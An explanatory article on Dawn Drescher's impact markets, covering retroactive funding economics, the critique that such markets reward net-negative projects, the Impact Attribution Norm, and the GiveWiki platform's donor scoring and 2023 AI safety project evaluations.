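# Dawn Drescher on impact markets, s-risks and funding AI safety

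## Who is Dawn Drescher, and how is their impact market meant to work?

Dawn Drescher, known online as Telofy, is a software engineer and a writer in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Their best-known proposal is the impact market, in which investors fund charitable projects early and hope to sell their share of the results to a funder later. Drescher has an MSc in computer science and 16 years of professional experience. They ran two charities that used events, music and art to raise money for animal rights and international development groups. They also founded EA Berlin, a local effective altruism group, and worked for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Drescher also spent a few years earning to give, which means doing paid work in order to donate,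 and funded work on invertebrate welfare and s-risks from AI.

Drescher then co-founded a small team, also called Impact Markets, which later ran a public evaluator of AI safety projects. By 2026 Drescher was looking for grantmaking roles. In June, commenting on Ozzie Gooen's *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), they offered to take over Gooen's research and software nonprofit, and wrote that their attempt to get back into AI safety grantmaking would "most likely fail". A month later, in a comment on Sophie Kim's *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026), they mentioned that they had applied to be a "field strategist", someone who looks for what a field lacks and scopes projects to fill the gap. Drescher still lists retroactive funding among the tools they would like to use.

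Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way of trading in good deeds in 2014, before Drescher's version. Under his "certificates of impact", whoever does something good can issue a certificate for it, and altruists treat owning the certificate as equivalent to doing the deed. The next year, in *usd10k of experimental ea funding*, Christiano and Katja Grace offered $10,000 in ten rounds for projects that people had already completed. They bought half the impact of a literature review on donation matching in the first round, as its author reported in *explaining impact purchases*.

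### From announcement to payout

In *Toward Impact Markets* (2022), Drescher developed this idea into a design for a whole market. A retroactive funder, or retro funder, pays for charitable results only after a project has achieved them. It announces what sort of results it values, but Drescher doesn't expect it to publish a formula, so people who want its money have to read what it writes, talk to its staff and form a view of its values. A project that hopes to sell to the retro funder then issues an impact certificate, a contract that defines a piece of charitable work and records who owns what share of its impact. Investors buy shares, which pays for the work. If the work succeeds, the retro funder buys the shares from whoever holds them by then. If it fails, nobody buys them and the investors lose their money.

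Without the investors, this would be a prize contest, which is of little use to someone who needs money before the prizes are awarded. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* that, on its own, a promise to reward good work later mostly encourages inexpensive things that people might have done anyway. Investors provide money up front on the strength of that promise. Founders, employees and advisers can hold shares too. A charity that can't match a candidate's market salary could offer a lower one plus, say, 1% of all its certificates, much as a start-up offers stock.

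Drescher has described impact markets as "markets to trade nonexcludable goods", meaning goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying. A retro funder who buys the impact of a published paper gains no new access to it, since the paper was already free to read. The funder gets only a certificate, which is a claim to have brought the paper about. That claim is worth money only if a buyer can tell what it covers and who else might make it.

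Drescher worked on rules for this with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. They consider it crucial that a certificate be as clear and concrete as possible, and that only the people who together hold the ordinary legal rights in whatever produced the impact may issue it. They were less sure about two other rules, which would let an owner retire a certificate permanently and require the system to work without changes to existing financial markets.

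Their example certificates range from good to hopeless. In the good one, a researcher will publish a paper that proves a stated result within a stated year. The researcher sells half the impact, the coauthor owns the other half, and there are no outside funders. A paper has clear owners and anyone can check whether it came out, so investors only have to bet on how much it will matter. The middling example is a certificate from Eve, who will hand out 1,000 copies of a vegan leaflet at Barbican Station in London between April and August 2022. The act is just as concrete, but its ownership is unclear. Some of the people Eve converts may go leafleting themselves and want to sell the impact of that, and Eve has kept back only 10% to satisfy them. The worst example is from Hancock, who promises to use superpowers "to do something for animal rights". An investor can't tell whether to price this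 like a corporate campaign or a stack of leaflets, and the wording would also cover harmful acts. A certificate for everything an organisation will ever do has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Even with clear certificates, someone could sell the same impact twice, for example by describing one evening first as "a fundraiser for Rethink Priorities" and later as "a fundraiser at a vertical farming expo". Drescher imagines that independent auditors would eventually catch this by comparing their lists. They also concede that, even with auditors, charities with countable outputs, such as papers or bednets, will find it easier to raise money than those that build a community or change people's career plans.

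The post follows a hypothetical project through the whole cycle. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that funds bednets, first checks that some retro funder still wants net distributions. Its staff decide how to split the impact among themselves, the foundation, their partners and their funders, and write the certificate. They negotiate a share with Concern Universal, the partner organisation that distributes the nets, and another with a venture capital firm that provides money. A year later, when the distribution is complete, a retro funder notices it, approves of the work and buys fractions of the certificate from every holder.

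Drescher also wrote a numerical example of a market with no retro funder. A jury of experts decides what was worth doing, and the investors and charities themselves pay into a common pot, each tying the contribution to a particular certificate. When the jury approves a project, money from the pot buys shares from its backers. In the example, the nets and their distribution cost $1 million, the backers pay $174,000 into the pot, and about $1.86 million from the pot, a fifth of its contents, later goes on their shares. The pot must therefore already hold more than $9 million, which would take contributions from the backers of about fifty such projects unless a donor supplied the money. Drescher admits that it took a while to find figures at which the venture capitalists make a profit. This is difficult because a market funded only by its own investors can't pay them all back after part of their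 money has been spent on nets.

### What the funder saves

So the design depends on outside funders, and on whether they would be better off paying late. Drescher argues that they would, using the example of a conference. Suppose a funder wants a conference to take place without too many deaths from Covid and to get at least 90% positive feedback. It spends a day assessing the team behind each proposal, but only one in five of the conferences it funds meets these goals. Each success therefore takes five days and five grants. If the funder waits and buys only the success, Drescher reasons, it can pay five times the amount of a grant and still be better off, because it has saved the five days and kept its money for longer.

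That is correct, but the gain is small. A funder who pays five times the price for one success in five saves no grant money at all. Suppose that a grant is $20,000 and a day of an evaluator's time is worth $1,000:

| How the funder gets one successful conference | Paid for conferences | Team evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds five proposals in advance | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| Buys one success at five times the grant | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
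| Buys one success from an investor who picks two winners in five and wants a 30% return | $65,000 | none | $65,000 |

In the second row the funder is 5% better off, and nobody would take the other side of the deal. An investor who backs the same five conferences spends $100,000 and gets $100,000 back a year later. With the 10% to 30% that Drescher's team assumes such investors could earn elsewhere, they would ask for $110,000 to $130,000, which is more than the conferences cost the funder in the first place. Only in the third row is there something to share, and it comes entirely from the investor's better judgement. (The table leaves out what that judgement costs the investor.)

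Drescher then doubles the factor from five to ten. A funder has to assess the intervention as well as the team, and if the five days spent on teams are half of its total evaluation time, retroactive funding halves that time, so Drescher multiplies the five by two. But this multiplies a saving in hours by a saving in dollars. The funder in the table still saves only five days, worth $5,000, so it can pay at most 5.25 times the grant without losing money. The factor would reach ten only if a day of evaluation cost as much as a grant, which may be true of a $1,000 grant for a piece of writing but is not true of a conference.

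The last item is interest. The funder pays a year or two later and meanwhile earns about 10% a year on its money, a factor of 1.1 for each year. But the investor pays a year or two earlier, forgoes at least as much, and will want it back in the price, so the two together gain nothing.

Drescher's headline claim was that impact markets could make "hits-based" funders, those who expect most of their grants to fail and a few to succeed enormously, one or two orders of magnitude more efficient. *Toward Impact Markets* lists the parts: savings of five to ten times from not carrying the risk of failed projects, two times from less evaluation and 1.5 times from paying later. A further factor of one to 20 would come from keeping reserves in the shares of charities instead of ordinary stocks, once such shares exist. Multiplied together, these factors give a range of 15 to 600. But the first and most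 important factor counts all the money that the funder no longer spends on failures, and somebody else now spends that money and expects to recover it. In the third row of the table, where the investor is twice as good at picking winners, the funder saves about 38%, which is far short of a tenfold gain.

The claim is more plausible as one about staff time. A funder with a hit rate of one in ten who looks only at successes has a tenth as many teams to assess, and Drescher argues separately that such a funder could grow tenfold with its existing staff. Staff time was a reasonable concern in 2022, when Drescher saw the large effective altruist funders reaching the limits of what their staff could evaluate. In the June 2026 comments under Gooen's post, Drescher still estimated that retroactive funding could raise grantmaking capacity 10 to 100 times. A tenfold increase is plausible for a funder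 whose grants fail nine times in ten, but a hundredfold increase would require a much lower success rate or some further saving. Drescher's own safeguard against harmful projects, the Impact Attribution Norm, also reduces the time saved, because under it the funder must judge the original plan as well as the result.

### Why the market suits long shots

If the gain comes from investors who know more or spend less than the funder, the market should work only where such an advantage is possible. Drescher's team turned this into a formula in Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders*. Divide the funder's cost of backing a project by the investor's cost, and call the result r_c. Divide the investor's estimate of the chance of success by the funder's estimate, and call that r_p. The investment is attractive if

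r_c × r_p > B,

where B is what a dollar would have grown to in a safe investment over the same period, for example 1.3 at 30% for one year.

Suppose a charity has done the same thing ten times without a failure and needs $1 million for an eleventh round, which will last a year. The funder thinks success is 99% likely, and the investor thinks it is 99.5% likely. The funder would pay at most $1 million divided by 0.99, or about $1.01 million, for the finished result. The investor won't put up the $1 million, because the profit would be at most about $10,000 and the same money could earn $100,000 or more elsewhere.

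Now suppose a team has the same budget but no track record, and the funder gives it a 10% chance of success while the investor gives it 20%. The funder would pay up to $10 million for a success. At that price, the investor would expect to receive $2 million on average for the $1 million spent. Even an investor who insists on an expected profit of 30% would accept $6.5 million, so the two can agree on any price from $6.5 million to $10 million. If the investor also thought the chance was 10%, the lowest acceptable price would be $13 million, which is more than the funder would pay, and there would again be no deal. A risky project therefore suits this market only if somebody understands its risk better than the funder does.

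Drescher's team can name several sources of such an advantage. An investor may specialise in a narrow field, know founders whom no funder has met, or buy computing time in bulk and pass it on cheaply. On a small grant, an investor who already knows the applicant can skip checks that would have cost the funder as much as the grant. These advantages are more common with individuals and young organisations than with established charities, whose records anyone can look up. Once success rates of 80% or 90% are normal for a type of project, knowing more than the funder gives an investor little advantage. In the bednet example, if a funder gives a distribution a 90% chance of success and a well-informed investor gives it 95%, the ratio is 1.06, which doesn't beat even a 10% return. Drescher acknowledged this and offered the nets only as an illustration.

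### Waiting for the result

Many long shots also take a long time to show results. Impact Markets gives the example of a scientific paper. Within one to three years it becomes fairly clear whether the authors have finished it and whether anyone reads it. Most of its impact is apparent after ten years, and after 15 years experts have more or less stopped changing their minds about it. A retro funder who waits longer can be more certain of the impact, but the investor's money is tied up in the meantime.

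The team calculated that an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere would accept a wait of eight to nine years, which looks far too long. The calculation assumes that checking a project costs as much as funding it, that the funder succeeds one time in ten and that the investor succeeds one time in five. A success is then worth 20 units to the funder (ten grants and ten checks) and costs the investor ten. The team compared the ten-unit profit with the growth of a single unit at 30% a year, which takes almost nine years to reach ten. But the investor put in ten units and only doubled them, which takes about 2.6 years at 30%. The team's own formula gives the same answer, since r_c is 1 and r_p is 2. On these assumptions, an investor can just about wait for the paper to come out, but certainly not for the experts' verdict a decade later.

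This makes the post's main proposal, a chain of retro funders, more important than its figures suggest. The first funder would buy the paper's impact after two or three years, when the investor needs to sell, and a later one would buy it from the first when more is known. Seen this way, investors and early retro funders do the same job and differ mainly in how much profit they want and how long they will wait for it.

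The later buyer can even be a company that has no money yet. It makes a binding commitment that if it becomes rich, it will spend part of its wealth on impact that certain trusted retro funders have bought before. For example, start-ups making cultured meat, which is grown from cells, need a lot of research into how to produce it cheaply at scale, and can't afford to do it all themselves. So they agree with an organisation such as Founders Pledge on what kinds of research they will pay for after they go public, and from which retro funders they will buy it. Retro funders can then buy that research today with some hope of getting their money back, and investors can fund it with some hope of selling. This is cheap for the start-ups because they pay only if they can easily afford to. An investor who believes in cultured meat but has no favourite company can bet on the field as a whole.

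The promise needs more careful pricing than it gets in the post. The team suggests that if one project in five turns out badly between the first purchase and the second, the later buyer might pay 120% of what the earlier one paid. But four sales at 120% return only 96% of the cost of five purchases, so the earlier funder would need 125% to break even, before any interest. The chance that the company never becomes rich requires a larger discount. If that chance is nine in ten, a promised dollar is worth ten cents today, and a first retro funder who wants the money back would have to hold promises with a face value of ten times what it spends. The chain probably makes sense only for funders who would have been happy to give the money away anyway and can treat the promise as a bonus.

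However long the chain is, investors have to believe that they will find a buyer when they want to sell. Drescher therefore asks retro funders to commit firmly to a budget and to give a few years' notice before they stop funding. In the June 2026 exchange with Gooen, Drescher suggested that $10 million might be enough to start retroactive funding on a large scale, and that $1 billion "could be the goal".

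## Would an impact market reward harmful projects?

An investor in an impact market can lose only the money they invested, but a project can do any amount of harm. Drescher calls this the distribution mismatch. *Toward Impact Markets* compares it to a first-aid quiz that counts only correct answers, so that someone who ticks every box gets full marks even though most patients would die if treated that way. Retro funders similarly pay for good results but charge nobody for bad ones.

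Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is 10 minus 45, or −35 units, so nobody who cares about the result should fund it. But an investor can buy the whole certificate for $1 million and sell it for $20 million if the project succeeds. If it fails, the certificate is worth nothing, however much harm the project did. On average, the investor receives $2 million and makes a profit of $1 million. Even if everyone agreed that the project was harmful on balance, the certificate would still be worth $2 million before the outcome was known.

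The incentive is even worse if the harm is extinction. Investors couldn't spend their money if they were dead, so they may consider only the outcomes in which they survive. In the example, they would be comparing $1 million with a certain $20 million. Some might not invest for fear of making the disaster more likely, but Drescher expects others to reason that somebody else will invest if they don't.

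Start-ups have a similar problem, which governments partly limit by taxing or restricting harmful activities. Drescher thinks charity may be worse in one respect, because there is less competition and so it is harder to argue that someone else would soon have done the same thing. Drescher worries most about projects that might lead either to "intergalactic utopia" or to a "suffering catastrophe", since the possible gains would attract investors and the possible losses wouldn't deter them.

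An impact market could reward harmful AI research. A commenter called MakoYass raised this concern on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a post by a crypto investor who hoped to sell the impact of successful grants. MakoYass expected that impact markets, as people were then designing them, would make the alignment problem worse. Much of the progress in AI consists of knowledge and software that anyone can use once they exist. A market in public goods pays for such work, though the harm may come much later. Drescher replied that a lot of AI research is already profitable, so an impact market might add little. That is true of products, but not of an insight published for free, which earns its author nothing today and could earn a great deal if retroactive funders bought its impact.

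### The Impact Attribution Norm

Drescher's main remedy is a rule for retro funders, the Impact Attribution Norm, which they earlier called Attributed Impact. The buyer estimates a project's value twice, ex ante from what people could know before the action and ex post from the results, and uses the lower figure. In the invented gamble, a success is worth 100 ex post but −35 ex ante, so the buyer values it at −35 and pays nothing. An investor who foresees this has no reason to put up the $1 million. Drescher compares such a gamble to prescribing a headache drug that kills 99 patients in 100. The doctor has acted wrongly even if the patient survives and the headache goes away.

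The norm also requires the buyer to consider everyone the project affects, including animals and future generations, whether or not anybody represents them on the market. It defines value as the gain from moral trade, a compromise between people with different values that each side prefers to acting alone. Drescher imagines one charity that protects a species of predator and another that protects its prey by making the predators infertile. Without the norm, both could sell their certificates at a high price even though their work roughly cancels out. The first charity would do better under the norm if it protected a species that mostly eats fruit.

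Drescher wants sellers to argue that their project is good or neutral from every moral point of view, or that it compensates for any harm in a way that those harmed would accept. Taken literally, this is a very demanding standard. A campaign against factory farming, for example, would presumably have to compensate farmers.

The norm also specifies what to compare a project with. Drescher would compare the seller's conduct with what would seem ordinary to someone who knew nothing about the seller. Otherwise, someone could attack blockchains regularly, stop for a while and sell the impact of not attacking. Under Drescher's comparison, that impact is worth nothing because most people never attack a blockchain.

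Sellers must make their own case in writing, and the buyer looks for weaknesses in it. Some of the people and animals affected can't negotiate, so the buyer has to guess what they would agree to. Drescher assumes that they would cooperate even with parties they can never communicate with, an assumption that also underlies evidential cooperation in large worlds. They would divide the gains by the Kalai bargaining solution, under which nobody's share shrinks when there is more to divide. Drescher isn't sure about either choice, but thinks that any bargaining rule is better than none.

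### Will the buyers follow it?

Ofer Givoli and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argued against relying on the norm to control the risk. Cotton-Barratt had worked with Drescher on the rules for certificates, and Givoli had pointed out the mismatch to Drescher early on. *Toward Impact Markets* thanks them and gives each 1% of the article's impact. They use Drescher's name for the problem, though they think Ryan Carey was probably the first to notice it.

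They doubt that retro funders will adopt the norm. A funder has to know about it, understand it and be willing to follow it, while the rule "you should buy impact that you like" is much easier to explain and spread. Careful funders can't make up for careless ones, because the price of a certificate depends on whoever will pay the most for it.

In the invented gamble, the investor breaks even if there is a 50% chance that somebody will pay $20 million for a success. Suppose each retro funder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the project, independently of the others. With 14 funders, the chance that at least one approves is 51%. Real funders read the same research and talk to each other, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would be lower. But a market that anyone can join might have far more than 14 funders.

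Drescher doubted that investors would risk much on a careless buyer who might turn up later. Drescher expected speculation more like the trade in internet domain names, where speculators buy thousands of names very cheaply, hoping to resell a few. An investor might have to wait five or 20 years, and could earn 10% to 30% a year elsewhere in the meantime. At 10%, $1 million would grow to about $6.7 million in 20 years. If the chance of finding a buyer were 1%, that buyer would have to pay about $670 million for the investment to match that return on average.

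This is a good argument about buyers nobody has heard of, but it is weaker if investors expect a rich one. Drescher had proposed that AI companies that became enormously wealthy might spend part of their windfall on impact. Later, to test their understanding of the criticism, Drescher wrote an imaginary conversation in which Givoli asks what would stop such a company from rewarding anyone it liked. "True. Nothing," Drescher answers, and offers to take the proposal down. The real Givoli did not endorse what the imaginary Givoli said, and Drescher added a note that they had failed the test.

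### Judging a gamble after it has paid off

Even a funder who follows the norm has to estimate how risky a project looked before it succeeded. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt expect hindsight bias to make such projects look safer than they were. The invented gamble has a negative ex ante value only if its chance of success was below one in three. A funder who knows it succeeded and guesses that the chance was 40%, when it was really 10%, would conclude that it had been a good idea.

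This matters less if the norm also sets the price. Suppose the funder pays $200,000 for each unit of the lower figure. At 40%, the project has an ex ante value of 10 units, so the certificate sells for $2 million instead of $20 million. That is far too little for an investor who succeeds one time in ten, so the norm works despite the funder's mistake.

But it would then stop good projects too. For example, a project might cost $1 million and have a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise do nothing. Its ex ante value is 10 units, or $2 million, so it is worth funding in advance. But if a retro funder pays only $2 million for a success, an investor would get back $200,000 on average, so nobody would invest. Drescher designed the market for this kind of long shot.

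So it makes sense to use the norm only to decide whether a funder buys, and to set the price some other way. Drescher seems to intend this, since they write that impact under the norm has no particular unit and that auctions would determine prices. A funder might offer $1,000 for progress on a problem, then $10,000, then $100,000, until good work appears. But if the norm doesn't affect the price, the funder who guesses 40% pays the full $20 million, and hindsight bias is as dangerous as the critics feared.

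As a remedy, Phil Trammell suggested to Drescher that sellers register their projects in advance and open prediction markets on their value, so that a funder could later look up what people had expected at the time. This would help if enough informed people were willing to bet on an obscure project. Registration would also stop a trick Drescher describes, where someone builds useless machines in secret, waits for a hurricane to change course and sells the impact of supposedly averting it.

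Some projects are hard to judge ex ante. One critic asked readers to imagine that everyone in effective altruism thought OpenAI harmful on balance. Investors who saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for its impact would still value that impact at about $100 million. Drescher guessed that early OpenAI had been very bad and that Anthropic was probably good, but felt "great uncertainty" about all of it. Drescher's rules for certificates would exclude OpenAI as a whole, but not a paper that tells other people how to build a more powerful AI.

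### Curators, short sellers and insurers

Drescher meant the norm to work alongside other safeguards. A marketplace can have curators who check every certificate, and it can admit only sellers, investors and funders whom they trust. The curators' work is easier if the market covers only one field. If it lists only AI safety research, they need expertise in only that subject and can quickly reject a terrorist's certificate. The team later narrowed its own platform this way. Drescher describes it in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally* (2023) as a platform for AI safety projects.

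But technological risks to human survival are also among the areas where impact markets worried Givoli and Cotton-Barratt most. A well-meant project there might speed up AI development, intensify competition between AI companies or draw attention to dangerous information. A narrow market excludes obviously bad projects, but the harmful ones that remain look much like the good ones. The team faced this problem in its first contest. One member thought the riskiest submission so far might be an article on the future of nuclear war, because it could give bad actors new ideas, but added that it could also be the most valuable.

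Curators will miss some harmful projects, so Drescher wants to pay people to find them. Anyone who shows that a listed project is harmful could sell the impact of having done so as an "exposé certificate". Investors might also sell short, betting that a certificate's price will fall, and then publish what they know. A commenter under the critique explained why shorting wouldn't be enough. In the invented gamble, the certificate is worth $2 million before the outcome is known, so someone who shorts it at $1.5 million loses $500,000 on average, however harmful the project is. Short sellers profit only when funders turn out to be less willing to pay than investors expected, so an exposé has to persuade the funders.

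Other commenters wanted to make investors pay for the harm. One, Harsimony, proposed that everyone involved in a project deposit money, which a retro funder could destroy if the project turned out badly. In the invented gamble, a deposit of a little over $1.1 million would be enough, because the investor would lose it nine times in ten. But rarer disasters require larger deposits. If the chance of disaster were 1% and the investor otherwise expected the same $1 million profit, the deposit would have to exceed $100 million.

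Compulsory insurance would deal with part of this problem. Insurers with their own money at stake would estimate the risk beforehand, and a trusted board would assess the damage afterwards. *Toward Impact Markets* contains a similar idea, though Drescher admits there that finding an assessment process that insurers trust will be difficult. For disasters that end civilisation, Drescher concedes that "no amount of collateral can realistically be enough". Deposits and insurance would therefore work best against moderate, easily recognised harms, which are not the ones that started the dispute.

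Drescher also considered deliberately making the market unprofitable, at least at first. Altruists would have given their money away anyway, so they would be glad to get 50% to 80% of it back, while people who wanted only a profit would stay out. This might well be the safest proposal, but it would give up the large pool of profit-seeking investors that was supposed to make the market better than ordinary grants.

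### Compared with what?

When another commenter in the thread with MakoYass listed ways around the norm, Drescher conceded that safeguards might reduce the risk "from 50% to 1% and then to 0.1%" but never to zero, and hoped that all the defences together would make impact markets "robustly better than the status quo". Much of the disagreement is about what the status quo is.

In its reply to the critique, Drescher's team treated an impact market as a kind of prize contest. Prizes also reward success without penalizing harm, and they don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. Anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer a reward for a dangerous project. Drescher also compared the market to a bazaar whose owner worries that thieves will sell stolen goods there. If security is good enough, thieves will prefer to sell elsewhere, and the bazaar won't increase theft.

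The critics replied that the mismatch affects ordinary, well-meaning investors rather than a separate class of thieves, and that most of these investors would never have looked for a reward on Twitter. Large retroactive funding for work on these risks did not yet exist, so a successful market would create an incentive that had hardly existed before, and others might copy the market with fewer safeguards. If harmful projects can already find money elsewhere, so can good ones, and nobody needs an impact market. The record of prizes is rather weak evidence because few of them have rewarded work that could end civilisation. Drescher themselves wanted more research into the harm that past prizes had done.

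The comparison with ordinary grants is less favourable to Drescher. A harmful project needs only one funder to mistakenly believe in it to get a grant, but in an impact market without safeguards, investors can pay for a project that nobody believes in. One critic asked readers to imagine that effective altruist funders set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years' time. Some projects would then get money because they might turn out well, while others would lose grants from funders who thought them good in advance. The critic tentatively thought this exchange would do harm, because no such funder would have chosen the new projects.

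That doesn't quite follow, because a funder may turn a project down, or never hear of it, for lack of information that an investor has. The same critic accepted that an efficient market would find some excellent projects this way. But an investor makes the same profit whether they know that a project is better than it looks or simply don't care how badly it could end, so the market depends entirely on the retro funders' judgement to separate the two cases.

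### What the critics asked for

Givoli and Cotton-Barratt thought, without great confidence, that launching impact markets was harmful on balance as things stood. They saw "very high potential" in the idea if somebody found a reliable way to avoid the risks. Until then, they asked that nobody launch a market without at least a weak consensus in the effective altruism community. Otherwise the most optimistic person would decide, even if everyone else had good reasons to hold back. They were especially worried about decentralised markets, which nobody can shut down, and about certificates for recruiting new retro funders.

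The two critics also applied their argument to the people who build impact markets. Someone who sets up a market might hope to sell the impact of that work for a large sum if the market does great good, but would not lose a comparable sum if it does great harm. The critics therefore asked funders to pay for such work only in advance and to promise never to buy its impact later. That would presumably have made the critics' own 1% shares in *Toward Impact Markets* worthless.

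Drescher's team noted that it had already opened a marketplace, without the consensus the rule required, before anyone had made the rule. It would finish the current contest but would not run another in July, and it offered both critics seats on a committee to vet certificates. It was reluctant to rule out retroactive payment for all work on impact markets, because it had begun using such payments to reward people who solved the markets' problems. The site ran on an ordinary server, not a blockchain, so the team could delete any certificate or "pull the plug at any time". One critic doubted that a shutdown would be so easy once people had spent time and money on certificates that would become worthless.

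## What did Drescher's team build, and what came of it?

In 2022 the team consisted of Drescher, Kenny Bambridge, Matt Brooks and Dony Christie. *Toward Impact Markets* asked donors for $100,000 to pay for more of the team's time, and $10,000 to $1 million to try out retroactive funding. It also described an auction platform the team wanted to build, where anyone could take a certificate from its owner by bidding, say, 10% more than the last price, and the charity would get part of the seller's profit. Prices there can only go up, so an investor who hears bad news about a project can't sell at a discount.

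The team's first experiment was more modest. They offered prizes for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and opened the small marketplace that Givoli and Cotton-Barratt had objected to.

Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that a lawyer had told him impact certificates are unregistered securities. In the United States, a marketplace could probably sell them only to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year. Drescher's team wanted something that anyone in the world could use without worrying about the law, so in 2023 it launched AI Safety Impact Markets, a site without certificates or investors. That October it renamed the site GiveWiki, which described it better. The company behind the site was GoodX, a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

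Drescher's talk *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* (2023) explains what the site was for. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, can research a $1 million grant thoroughly, but it makes few grants below $50,000 because checking an unfamiliar applicant costs too much for so small a sum. Meanwhile, some AI safety projects were struggling to raise $2,000. Start-ups at that stage get money from friends, family and business angels, and Drescher hoped that individual donors could do the same for charities. Some of these donors work in AI safety and hear about good projects every day. GiveWiki was supposed to let donors who have well-paid jobs elsewhere, and only a few hours a year to think about their donations, follow the choices of those who work in the field.

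### How the donor score works

A donor registers a past donation by entering its date and amount, and the charity can veto the entry if it is wrong. Evaluators later give each project credits for what it has achieved. A donor's score rises with the size of each donation, how early it came and how many credits the project received. GiveWiki then ranks projects by a "support score", which is higher if donors with good records gave early and gave a lot.

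For example, suppose Asha and Bruno each gave $1,000 to the same project, Asha on the first day and Bruno some months later, when a donation counts half as much. The evaluators give the project 600 credits. If they share these in proportion to their discounted donations, Asha's score is 400 and Bruno's is 200. The discount and the simple sharing rule are invented for this example.

To rank projects, GiveWiki weights donors by their position, counted from the bottom, rather than by their scores, so Asha has a weight of two and Bruno a weight of one. With 92 donors, the best would have a weight of 92 and the second best 91, even if the best donor's score were a thousand times higher. Drescher chose this method because they assume that wealth is distributed much more unequally than expertise, and the score depends partly on how much a donor can afford to give.

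Asha becomes the first donor to a new project and gives it $500. With her weight of two, the donation would normally be worth 1,000 points of support. But GiveWiki ignores any donor who accounts for more than 90% of a project's support, so her donation doesn't count yet. If Bruno then gives $200, he adds only 100 points because he gave later. Asha's share is still 91%, so only Bruno's points count. If he gives $300 instead, Asha's share falls to 87%, both donations count, and the project has 1,150 points rather than 100.

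Unlike an investor in an impact market, Asha never gets any money back. An investor who chooses well makes a profit and can invest more next time, which gives good investors more influence on prices. GiveWiki also gives more influence to donors who choose well. Asha's reward is that other people may give to the same projects, which is worth something only if enough of them use the site.

Without profits, Asha also has much less reason to gamble on a dangerous project, though some mismatch between gains and losses remains. GiveWiki adds up a donor's points from different projects. A donor who backs a failure loses the donation but apparently no points, and nobody has to register donations they regret. Someone who can afford to give to everything could therefore build up a good record.

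Drescher saw all this as the first of three phases. Once the site had more than 100 active users a month, the best donors would receive play money and use it to act as evaluators themselves. In the third phase, people would trade the credits for dollars, much as companies trade carbon credits, and governments or foundations could place standing orders for them. GoodX would then charge fees for registering and verifying projects. Drescher described this phase as "in the distant future".

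### The evaluation of November 2023

Three people could do the early evaluations and settle their differences in a call. For the third round, *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (Drescher, 2023) lists ten outside evaluators, some of whom turned out not to have time. The evaluators looked at projects with small budgets, mostly at work from 2023. They scored individual outputs, such as a paper or an event recording, and divided 1,000 credits among whole projects.

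The first method failed. After eight weeks, only ten outputs had scores from more than one evaluator, and only two had scores from more than two. AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events were far ahead, but Drescher attributed this largely to the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of many uncertain estimates is probably too high.

One evaluator thought that a social event on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022, a large AI conference, had about 300 times the impact of the reference output, a YouTube video about AI takeover. The evaluator took this estimate from someone's model of the value of such events, and rated an AI safety "unconference" at the same conference even higher. Another evaluator, who had attended the unconference, found it very useful for meeting people already in the field but not for recruiting new people.

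With so few evaluators, an estimate like this can decide the result. If one person rates an event at 300 and nine others rate it at one, the average is 31. Giving each evaluator a fixed budget of credits limits this effect. If there are only two projects, and one evaluator gives 997 credits to the first and three to the second while the other nine split theirs equally, the first project ends up only 22% ahead. The team therefore used only the credits from this round and planned to drop the other method.

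The instructions for the credits included a simple version of the Impact Attribution Norm. Evaluators were to consider how good a project had looked beforehand, so that a bad one wouldn't score highly just because it "got unpredictably lucky", and whether somebody else would have done the work anyway. But a budget of credits is a poor way to record harm. One evaluator worried that a code-generation paper by the research organisation FAR AI had contributed to AI capabilities and so done more harm than good. FAR AI still came first, with 1,768 credits. It and AI Safety Events together received 30% of the total.

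The evaluators also ignored the projects' costs. Drescher had no good data on these, and argued that donors to an overpriced project already lose out, since they could have given the money to something better. That makes sense if a project's donors share its credits, because each dollar given to an expensive project then earns fewer of them. But ignoring costs makes the credits a bad guide for new donors, who want to know how much good their next dollar will do. A commenter called calebp was "very confused" about what to conclude from the results and asked whether FAR AI had really been about as impactful as AI Safety Events over the past year. Drescher said yes, except that the events were from 2022, and advised readers not to focus too much on the credits.

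The credits affect the recommendations only indirectly, through the donor scores, so the two rankings look quite different:

| Project | Credits in the third round | Support score, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 1,768 (first of 21) | 213 |
| AI Safety Events | 1,457 (second) | Not recommended, for lack of donation data |
| EA Hotel, which offers housing to people doing charitable work | 842 (third) | Over 200 |
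| Simon Institute, which works on international governance | 490 (ninth) | 213 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 96 (last) | Over 200 |
| Alignment Research Center | Not on the list | 212 |

The ranking is meant to differ somewhat from the evaluators' scores, because a donor who was right about one project should have some influence on the ranking of others, including those that nobody has evaluated yet. But AI Safety Events did extremely well with the evaluators and still missed the list because too few of its donors had registered. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was recommended even though the evaluators ranked it last.

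### Whose judgement was it?

A month later, *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023) recommended FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center, based on donations by 220 donors to 88 projects. Only 36 donors had supplied their own records. Drescher had taken most of the others from public sources, including the published grants of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. In the full ranking, parts of which were private, the top three donors were the investor Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the by then defunct Future Fund.

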